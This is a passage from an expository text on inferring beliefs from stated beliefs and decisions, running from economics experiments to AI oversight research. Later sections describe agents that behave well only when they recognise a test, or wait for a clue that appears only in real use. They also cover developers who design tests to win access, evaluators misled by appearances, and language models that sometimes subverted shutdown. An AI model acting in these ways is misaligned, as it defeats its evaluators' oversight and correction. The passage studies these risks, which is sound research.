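Economists have compared words and decisions in laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the money payoffs and can see what the other player does. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 students at New York University each play 60 rounds of a game against the same opponent. Both players chose Green or Red. One player in each pair earned the following points, worth five cents each.

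| | Opponent chooses Green | Opponent chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Green | 6 | 3 |
| Player chooses Red | 3 | 5 |

If q is the player's credence that her opponent will choose Green, the expected payoff is 6q + 3(1 − q) for choosing Green and 3q + 5(1 − q) for choosing Red. Green is at least as good as Red when q is 0.4 or more, so the game has a threshold credence, as an access decision does. Before each choice, players stated how likely they thought their opponent was to make each move, and a quadratic scoring rule set their earnings for accuracy.

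Players chose the best reply to the belief they had just stated in 1,272 of 1,680 choices, or about three-quarters, compared with half for random choices. Nyarko and Schotter also inferred each player's belief from the opponent's past moves, using either the latest move or the average of all of them. The beliefs inferred by each method fitted only about 55 per cent of the choices.

The statements were therefore good evidence of what the players would do, but not especially good forecasts of what their opponents would do. Players earned an average of $4.26 for the accuracy of their stated beliefs and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the average of their opponent's past moves. An evaluator's statement could likewise be a good guide to her next decision even if it is a poor guide to the agent.

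Agreement between a statement and a choice also doesn't prove that the stated belief caused the choice. Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge that players might have chosen a move for some other reason and announced a belief to justify it. An evaluator who has already decided to admit an agent might likewise say "95 per cent" to justify that decision.

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people's decisions and stated beliefs agreed much less often. People played 14 games once each, with three options per player, and stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each option. On average, they failed to choose the best reply to their own stated belief in almost half of the games. Occasional random mistakes don't explain this, because a statistical test that allowed for noise in the decisions still rejected the hypothesis that the choices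 and statements came from the same beliefs.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people's stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. According to the 2004 version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, people seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when stating a belief than when playing. Similarly, an evaluator might think mainly about her deadline when she grants access, and consider what the agent might want only when someone asks her whether it is safe. Her belief would then differ between the two occasions without any new information.

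### Why the rates differ

The percentages from these experiments aren't directly comparable, because someone choosing at random picks the best reply half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. One rough correction is to assume that people follow their stated belief in some proportion of cases and choose at random in the rest.

| Experiment | Options | Best replies to stated beliefs | Proportion following the stated belief, if the rest are random |
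|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli, main experiment | 4 | 68% | 58% |

The third row comes from *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, in which Rey-Biel had people play ten games once each. So playing a three-option game only once doesn't by itself produce results as low as Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's.

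*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven earlier studies with consistency rates from 52 to 89 per cent, and suggests that people are less consistent when they are less certain of their beliefs. In the paper's main experiment, 55 people completed 24 tasks. In each task, they chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier participants' choices.

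Seeing more of these choices did not make people more consistent overall. Wolff and Folli then adopted a model in which a person has a range of credences, some more likely to come to mind than others. She draws one from the range when she acts and another when she answers a question. New information that contradicts what she thought can widen the range and so make her less consistent.

With two options, let e be the chance that a draw favours the option that her average credence does not. Her choice and statement agree if both draws favour the same option, which has a probability of (1 − e)² + e². When e is 0.15, this is 0.745, so fairly small fluctuations could account for the three-quarters agreement that Nyarko and Schotter found.

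Wolff and Folli developed this explanation after seeing their first results, so they tested it on 58 new people, who stated their beliefs, waited seven seconds and stated them again without any new information. Only five people gave the same box the lowest probability both times in all six rounds, and 30 changed the box in at least half of the rounds. The second question mentioned an interest in whether estimates change, which may have encouraged some of this. But as the model predicts, people whose choice had fitted their first statement were about 20 percentage points more likely to give the same box the lowest probability again.

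The evaluator could have said 60 per cent because she draws a new credence each time she decides or answers a question. Suppose the chance that she draws a credence below x is x⁴, so her average credence is 0.8. She would draw a credence above 0.9, and grant access, about 34 per cent of the time. When she drew again to answer the observer's question, she would say 60 per cent or less about 13 per cent of the time. Neither her decision nor her statement would misrepresent a fixed credence, and the observer would do better to ask her on several occasions and average her answers.

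This explanation doesn't exclude the others. Wolff (2018), in *If I Don't Trust Your Preferences, I Won't Follow Mine*, names inaccurate reports and unstable preferences as other possible reasons for the mismatch. Experimenters control how much money people win, but not how much those people care about the money or about the other player.

Asking people what they believe can also change their decisions. Nyarko and Schotter saw no major difference in play when another 26 students played without stating any beliefs. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, did find a difference in a similar repeated game, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose possible payoffs were very unequal. They also found that beliefs estimated from opponents' past actions could predict a player's choices better than her stated beliefs. The advantage that Nyarko and Schotter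 found for stated beliefs may therefore depend on the game and on how researchers estimate beliefs from actions.

### Economists' distrust of what people say

For much of the 20th century, economists held that "one should believe only what people do, not what they say" (Manski 2004, *Measuring Expectations*). Manski looked for the scientific basis of this view and found little. One influence was a 1946 criticism of economists who interviewed businessmen about their expected costs and revenues. Another was research from the 1950s and early 1960s that found people's verbal assessments of their future finances did not help predict what they bought.

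Manski argues that economists drew too broad a conclusion from these episodes. Phrases such as "fairly likely" mean different things to different people, so a question that asks for a probability may work better. In 1966, the economist Thomas Juster asked consumers for the probability that they would buy a car or a household appliance. Their answers predicted purchases better than yes-or-no answers about whether they intended to buy.

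Manski's main argument for asking people what they believe is that choices alone, like those of Anna and Ruth, fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, such as $10. If the other player accepts, they divide it that way, and otherwise both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that they care about fairness. But a selfish proposer who thinks the chance of acceptance equals the share offered will also offer $5, because he expects that to earn him $2.50 on average, more than any other offer.

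A proposer's stated expectations can help to show whether he is selfish or fair-minded. Suppose he says that the other player would certainly accept $5 and has a 75 per cent chance of accepting $2.50. A selfish proposer who believed this would offer $2.50 and earn an average of 0.75 × $7.50 = $5.63, so an offer of $5 suggests a concern for fairness. But if he says that the chance of acceptance is only one in three at $2.50 and rises to certainty at $5, his statement doesn't help to distinguish the two, because both would offer half.

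Manski mostly assumes that people's answers match their beliefs. An observer who assumes the same about the evaluator can use her stated 60 per cent to learn about her utilities. If he instead trusts his table of utilities, he has to reject her figure. If he trusts both, he has to conclude that she didn't choose the option with the higher expected utility. He can't determine from a single decision which of these assumptions to make.

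### Promises made to AI agents

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what people told an AI agent they would do with what they did. Forty-two participants from a Chinese university each played five games of six rounds, 1,260 rounds in all, against agents built on the language model GPT-4o. In each round, the person could talk with the agent before both sides chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 2 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, that side got 3 and the other got nothing.

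People did what they had announced 74.3 per cent of the time. Their announcements were of some use in predicting their decisions, because they cooperated in 74 per cent of the rounds in which they had said they would, compared with about 49 per cent of all other rounds.

Zhang and colleagues then had eight language models forecast each decision from earlier decisions, from the dialogue, or from both. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher chance of cooperation to a randomly chosen round in which the person cooperated than to one in which the person defected. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

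| What the forecasting models received | Score |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.70 |
| Earlier decisions | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.79 |

The dialogue therefore added nothing detectable to what the earlier decisions had already shown, partly because the models relied too heavily on what people said. In rounds with an announcement, adding the current round's dialogue to the current game's earlier decisions raised the models' accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent when people kept their word, but lowered it from 65 to 17 per cent when they broke it.

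But ignoring the statements would also have been a mistake. In 53 rounds, people announced a decision they had not yet made in that game, and they kept their word 40 per cent of the time. The models forecast a 13 per cent chance of this without the dialogue and a 69 per cent chance with it. When Zhang and colleagues added a record of what each person had said and then done in earlier rounds, the average forecast fell to 40 per cent. This suggests that an observer should judge a new statement by whether the same person followed through on earlier ones, although 53 rounds from 20 people is a small sample.

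The study tests statements of intention, not of belief. "I will cooperate" describes the speaker's next move, and she may say it to persuade the agent to cooperate, whether or not she plans to cooperate herself. "The agent is 60 per cent likely to be safe" doesn't say what the evaluator will do, and granting access conflicts with it only if she has enough to lose. So the 74.3 per cent doesn't measure how often people's stated beliefs are accurate.

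### Combining the decision and the statement

An observer who has no reason to rely entirely on either the decision or the statement can treat both as noisy signals of the evaluator's credence. He can apply Bayes' rule as he did to a noisy grant, and also multiply the probability of each possible credence by the chance that she would say 60 per cent if she held it.

Suppose her credence is either 0.6 or 0.95. If her choices are noisy, with b = 0.1 in the logit rule, she would grant access 4.7 per cent of the time at 0.6 and 62 per cent of the time at 0.95, so her decision favours 0.95 by about 13 to 1. If her reports follow a bell curve around her credence with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, her statement favours 0.6 by about 15 to 1, and the two signals nearly cancel out. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the statement favours 0.6 by more than 450 to 1 and outweighs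 the decision.

The next table applies the method to every credence from 0 to 1, with all credences equally likely beforehand. Any report that would fall below 0 per cent counts as 0, and any that would fall above 100 counts as 100. Each cell gives the probability-weighted average of her possible credences, followed by the probability that her credence is at least 0.9.

| Standard deviation of her reports | Noisy choices (b = 0.1) | Careful choices (b = 1) |
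|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.69; 1% | 0.92; 71% |
| 20 points | 0.80; 24% | 0.94; 89% |

Based on the decision alone, the second figure was 47 per cent for noisy choices and 93 per cent for careful ones. The statement matters a great deal when choices are noisy and much less when they are careful, because someone who chooses carefully almost never grants access with a credence far below 0.9.

The observer can estimate both kinds of error by testing her. He could tell her what proportion of the agents in each of several batches are safe, then see how consistently she admits agents from batches above her threshold and refuses those from batches below it. He could ask for her credence twice, a week apart, to see how much her answers vary, but repeating the question won't reveal a constant bias, such as always saying 60 when she thinks 80. The calculation also assumes that the two errors are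 independent. If the agent reassured her just before she granted access and answered the question, that conversation may have distorted both signals, in which case he learns less from the two together than the calculation implies.

Sometimes an evaluator's words and decision disagree so much that the observer should question his other assumptions. If her choices are careful and her reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, only about 1 in 2,200 evaluators who grant access would say 60 per cent or less. Suppose he had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that her loss from an unsafe agent was 15 rather than 90. With a loss of 15, her threshold is 0.6, and a grant followed by "60 per cent" is about 320 times as likely as it is with a loss of 90. He should now be about 94 per cent sure that her loss is 15. If it is, his best estimate of her credence is about 0.67, not the 0.92 in the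 table.

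## How does AI alignment research use evaluators' beliefs, and what if the agent tries to shape them?

Many AI systems learn from people's opinions of their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators score an agent's outputs or choose between them, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more common. But evaluators can only judge what they think the agent did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

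Lang and Forré solve this by applying the feedback to what the evaluator believed she saw. If she gave a good rating because she thought the hand was holding the ball, the rating shows that she values grasping, and training can then reward real grasping.

### Inferring values from beliefs

Lang and Forré describe each output by its features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The evaluator believes that each feature is present to some degree, and each feature has a value for her. Her feedback is the sum

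score = (believed strength of feature 1 × its value) + (believed strength of feature 2 × its value) + …

The output's true worth to the evaluator is calculated from the same values but with the actual strengths of the features. Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator's beliefs are known and infer her values, whereas an observer of access decisions knows her values and infers her beliefs.

One of their examples has four programs, and the table shows what the evaluator believes about each. The scores are added for illustration.

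| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Program D's score shows that validity is worth 4. Syntax errors must then be worth −3 and simplicity 1. These values also fit program C, since 3 × (−3) + 2 × 4 = −1.

Program D contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator missed it. A training system that modeled her as having seen it would infer that vulnerabilities have a value of 0 for her, because she gave D the same score as a valid program without one. A system that modeled her actual belief would avoid this mistake, but it still couldn't determine how much she minds vulnerabilities. She never thought she saw one, so her scores fit a value of +10 as well as −10.

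Lang and Forré call what the evaluator's feedback leaves undetermined the "ambiguity". To find it, they take every change to her values that would leave all her scores the same and calculate how it would change the true worth of each possible output. If none of these changes affects the worth of any output, the model is "complete", and her feedback is enough to work out what she wants. If nothing else is known about her values, completeness requires the true features of every possible output to be a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the outputs she scored.

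The four programs don't meet this condition, but a fifth can complete the model. Suppose she notices a vulnerability in an otherwise valid program and gives it −6. Since validity is worth 4, a vulnerability must be worth −10. She is still wrong about program D, but her mistake does no harm as long as the system knows what she believed about it.

In practice, nobody has a full list of the features an evaluator cares about, let alone her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every combination of goals and feedback that the true model allows, and is itself complete. Their preliminary proposal is to build one from the internal representations of large AI models. The paper is theoretical.

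Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study a related problem where the system doesn't know the evaluator's beliefs in advance. In their example, the evaluator compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure. She prefers the clip where it moves left, because she wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left side of the grid reappears on the right, near the treasure. A system that assumes her beliefs are correct will conclude that she likes the left edge for its own sake.

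Marklund and Van Roy instead model her choice as depending on the rewards during a clip plus the future reward she expects from the point where it ends. Her mistake about the grid affects only the second part. If two clips end at the same point, that part is the same for both, so her choice between them depends only on the rewards during the clips. They prove that rewards inferred this way match her goals even if her beliefs are false, provided a reward function can express her goals and she judges each clip by how she imagines it would continue.

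### Inferring beliefs from a score

An observer who knows the evaluator's values can use Lang and Forré's equation to learn about her beliefs. The following derivation extends their model and is not one of their results.

Suppose he knows the four values from the example, and she gives a new program a score of 4. She may think it is valid, has no vulnerability and isn't simple. Or she may think it is valid and simple but has a 10 per cent chance of containing a vulnerability, which also gives 4 + 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 4. One score fixes only one linear combination of her beliefs, so many sets of beliefs give the same score.

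Scoring more programs doesn't solve this. Each new program gives the observer another equation but also adds unknowns, because the evaluator's beliefs about one program may not apply to the next. When Lang and Forré infer values, the unknowns stay the same, so each new program only adds an equation.

The access decision is easier because it has only two possibilities, whose probabilities add up to 1. With the usual values of 10 and −90, a score of 5 means her credence is exactly 0.95, whereas a grant would show only that it was at least 0.9.

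If the agent might also be careless, a score no longer determines the evaluator's credence that the agent is safe. With the earlier values of 10 for a safe agent, −20 for a careless one and −90 for a malicious one, a score of 2 fits any credence in "safe" from 0.73 (if she suspects only carelessness) to 0.92 (if she suspects only malice). As with access decisions, a second task with different stakes would narrow the range.

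### Do beliefs about an agent's abilities change people's preferences?

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) argues that evaluators also consider what an agent can do. A self-driving car may save time by taking a road along a cliff, but only a car that drives well should try it. An evaluator who prefers this route because she overestimates the car may train it to take a road it can't drive safely.

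In the simplest example, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a second move where the agent either gains or loses 10. The risky action is better if the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to make the right second move. An evaluator who prefers the risky action therefore reveals a belief about the agent's ability, just as granting access reveals a belief about its safety.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real preferences. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster, in a way that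 would be dangerous if the car made a mistake.

People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 65 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. The control group didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups, so we can't tell which video had the effect.

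The result also warrants some caution. Only 46 people remained in each group after attention checks and steps to equalise the groups, and the researchers used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Participants' written comments were more negative after the crash video, which suggests that it changed their opinion of the car. But the video may also have reminded them that crashes are terrible and made them care more about avoiding one. Asking participants how likely they thought a crash was would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

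Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how an evaluator's wrong beliefs affect training. Their agent crossed a grid bordered by cliffs, and the simulated evaluator was either right or wrong about how often it moved at random. When half the agent's moves were random, the trained agent earned an average of −7.4 if the evaluator knew this and −8.5 if she thought none were. When none were random, it earned an average of 7.9 if she knew this and 3.5 if she thought half were.

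But correct beliefs didn't always give the best result. An agent that made 10 per cent of its moves at random earned 3.1 if the evaluator assumed it made no random moves and 1.5 if she knew the true figure. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour at intervals during training.

### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

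A belief that an agent is safe is partly a belief about its goals. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested how well people can infer a goal from movement. They showed 200 online workers 25 paths each, on a six-by-six grid with two possible goals, and asked which goal the agent was trying to reach. The workers were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

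A second experiment gave similar results. Its 300 workers each saw 30 scenarios, with between four and eight moves shown at a time, and earned three cents for every goal they identified. When the AI had not been trained to make its goal obvious, they were right about 55 to 60 per cent of the time.

These figures suggest that an evaluator shouldn't become much more confident after a brief look at an agent's behaviour. If she correctly identifies both safe and unsafe agents 59 per cent of the time, a judgement of "safe" should raise her credence that the agent is safe from 0.80 to only about 0.85. The figures don't show that people are bad at reading goals in general, because a few moves may fit either goal equally well.

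Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the workers' answers. A model based on the assumption that people expect an agent to take the shortest path matched 50 per cent of the answers. Another, based on the assumption that they expect an agent to move as people do, detours included, matched 58 per cent. Predicting that the worker would always answer correctly would have matched 59 per cent, more than either model.

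Even so, the second model was useful for designing agents. When Yu and colleagues rewarded an AI in training for movements from which the model could infer its goal, people identified the goal much more often. In another experiment, 400 people played a game in which they and an AI earned points by reaching the same type of goal. The AI that took their beliefs into account was the most successful partner. In one layout, it moved upwards first to show that it was heading for a star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to the star. An AI trained only by playing against itself moved downwards first, and only 5 of its 13 partners chose the same goal.

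### When the agent learns from the evaluator's decision

An agent can also treat an evaluator's decision as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −90. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 5, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows the plan's value and chooses rationally, she will allow the plan only if it is good for her, so letting her decide has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If she doesn't switch the robot off, it learns that its plan is good for her.

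Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position never does better by disabling its off switch. If it thinks its plan has any chance of being good and any chance of being bad, it does strictly better by leaving the decision to her.

The proof assumes that the human chooses rationally. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting her decide is worth 9.5 − 14e, which is better than acting immediately only if e is below about 0.32. If the robot were 99.9 per cent sure that its plan was good, it would let her decide only if e were below about 0.009. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where the car shouldn't give the child an off switch.

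Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a version in which the robot learns the human's utilities from her choices. They prove that when her rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her control only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. They also show that people can look less rational than they are. Someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days, and a robot that doesn't allow for this will mistake her indecision for error.

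In the off-switch game, the robot infers from the human's permission that its plan really is good, whereas an observer of access decisions infers only that the evaluator believes the agent is safe. The robot's inference is reasonable because the human knows the plan's value. If she had only the robot's information, she would allow the plan at a credence of 0.95, and the robot would learn nothing new from her permission.

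The game also assumes that the robot has no goals of its own. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several large language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### When the agent wants access

Suppose an agent wants access whether or not it is safe, and the agent or its developer can choose what evidence the evaluator sees. Economists have studied this kind of influence since *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge thinks 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can design any investigation but must report the result honestly.

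If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when the investigation incriminates someone, she is exactly 50 per cent sure of their guilt and convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, though she knows only 30 per cent are guilty.

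The same reasoning applies to access. Suppose the evaluator is 30 per cent sure that an agent is safe before she sees any evidence, and grants access only if she is at least 90 per cent sure. A developer who wants access does best with a test that passes every safe agent and one in 21 unsafe ones. Out of 210 agents, all 63 safe ones and 7 of the 147 unsafe ones pass. The evaluator is therefore 63/70 = 90 per cent sure that an agent that passes is safe, and she grants it access.

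She grants access to 70 of the 210 agents, or one in three. If she understands how the test works, no other test can lead her to grant access more often, because her credences after the test must average 0.3, and so can reach 0.9 in at most 0.3/0.9, or one-third, of cases. The developer gains much less than the prosecutor did, because a perfectly accurate test would already have led to access in 30 per cent of cases.

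The evaluator, however, gains 630 in total from the 63 safe agents and loses 630 from the 7 unsafe ones, so she does no better than if she had refused them all. With a perfectly accurate test, she would have gained the 630 without the loss.

An observer who sees her grant access will correctly infer that her credence is at least 0.9, and that credence is reasonable given the evidence. But it is only as reliable as the evidence, and someone else chose a test that would bring her exactly to her threshold.

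To do this, the developer must know the evaluator's threshold. Robertson similarly argues that when a judge especially dislikes convicting innocent people, the prosecutor needs to know precisely how strong this dislike is. Suppose the developer thinks the evaluator's threshold is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.95. A favourable result from a test designed for 0.9 is enough only if her threshold is 0.9, so this test leads to access one time in six on average. A favourable result from a test designed for 0.95 is enough in either case, so that test leads to access 0.3/0.95, or 32 per cent, of the time. The developer therefore does better with the second test, so the evaluator gets better evidence when the developer is unsure how much she needs.

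The limit of one in three also depends on her understanding the test. As Kamenica (2019) explains, the theory concerns people who know how their information was generated and respond to it rationally. Suppose the test passes 49 of the 147 unsafe agents, but she thinks it passes only 7. She will admit 53 per cent of the agents and be 90 per cent sure that each one is safe, although only 63 of the 112 that pass, or 56 per cent, are safe. The observer will still be right about her credence, but he would be wrong to adopt it because it is too high.

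### Testing an agent that may be pretending

An agent can weaken a test by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study an evaluator who can test an agent before deciding whether to use it. A safe agent always behaves well, while an unsafe one wants to misuse its access but must first pass the evaluator's tests.

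If the agent can recognise a test, both kinds will pass, and the evaluator learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluator can make the tests look exactly like real use and erase the agent's memory between them. Because the agent can't tell whether it is in a test, it can only choose how often to behave well overall, and can't behave well in the tests and badly afterwards.

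Suppose she commits to granting access only if the agent behaves well in all of N tests. An unsafe agent gains R if it misuses its access and loses 1 if it gets access but behaves well. Being refused is worth 0 to it. If it behaves well with probability q each time, its expected payoff is

q^N × [(1 − q)R − q].

The first part is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it can expect after passing. The payoff is highest when

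q = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The table shows the results when R is 1 and the evaluator's credence that the agent is safe starts at 0.3.

| Tests | How often an unsafe agent behaves well | Its chance of passing every test | Her credence after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, if it can recognise them | Always, in tests | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 0.97 |
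| 10 | 45.5% | 0.04% | 0.999 |

After ten perfect results, the evaluator's credence should be 0.999 if the agent couldn't recognise the tests and 0.3 if it could. So to infer her belief from the results, an observer also needs to know whether she thinks the agent could recognise the tests.

Hiding the tests also changes her threshold. An unsafe agent that has passed three tests still doesn't know that its access is now real, so it behaves well 37.5 per cent of the time. If good behaviour is worth 10 to her and misuse −90, granting access to an unsafe agent has an expected utility of −52.5. Her threshold is then 52.5/62.5 = 0.84, so she can reasonably grant access with a credence of 0.89. An observer who assumed the usual threshold of 0.9 would overestimate her credence.

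Some unsafe agents may want access enough to behave well most of the time. If R is 19, an agent still gains from access as long as it behaves well less than 95 per cent of the time. By running many tests and committing to admit any agent that behaves well in nearly 95 per cent of them, the evaluator can get even an unsafe agent to behave well almost that often. Admitting it is then worth nearly 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 to her. In this case, granting access shows only that she expects the agent to behave well often enough, not that she thinks it is safe.

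This second strategy works only if she can commit to it. If admitting a known unsafe agent were worthwhile, she would be tempted to admit it whatever its results, and the agent would then have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment, hidden tests can give her at most what she would get by admitting only safe agents, which is 3 per agent at a starting credence of 0.3.

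If she can't erase the agent's memory, she can choose the number of tests at random, so that it never knows whether the next task is real. This can work as well as erasing its memory, but again only if she commits to a plan. The plan must sometimes give the agent access before she has learned anything about it. Without that commitment, an unsafe agent can wait until it has completed the largest number of tests she would run, and then misuse its access. Because she can foresee this, she does no better than if she decided without testing. With a starting credence of 0.3, she should refuse access.

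An agent may also notice clues about whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that many tests with erased memory can still identify nearly every unsafe agent, as long as every clue the agent might see in real use also keeps appearing in tests. If some clue appeared only in real use, an unsafe agent could behave well until it saw that clue, and a perfect test record would leave the evaluator's credence at 0.3.
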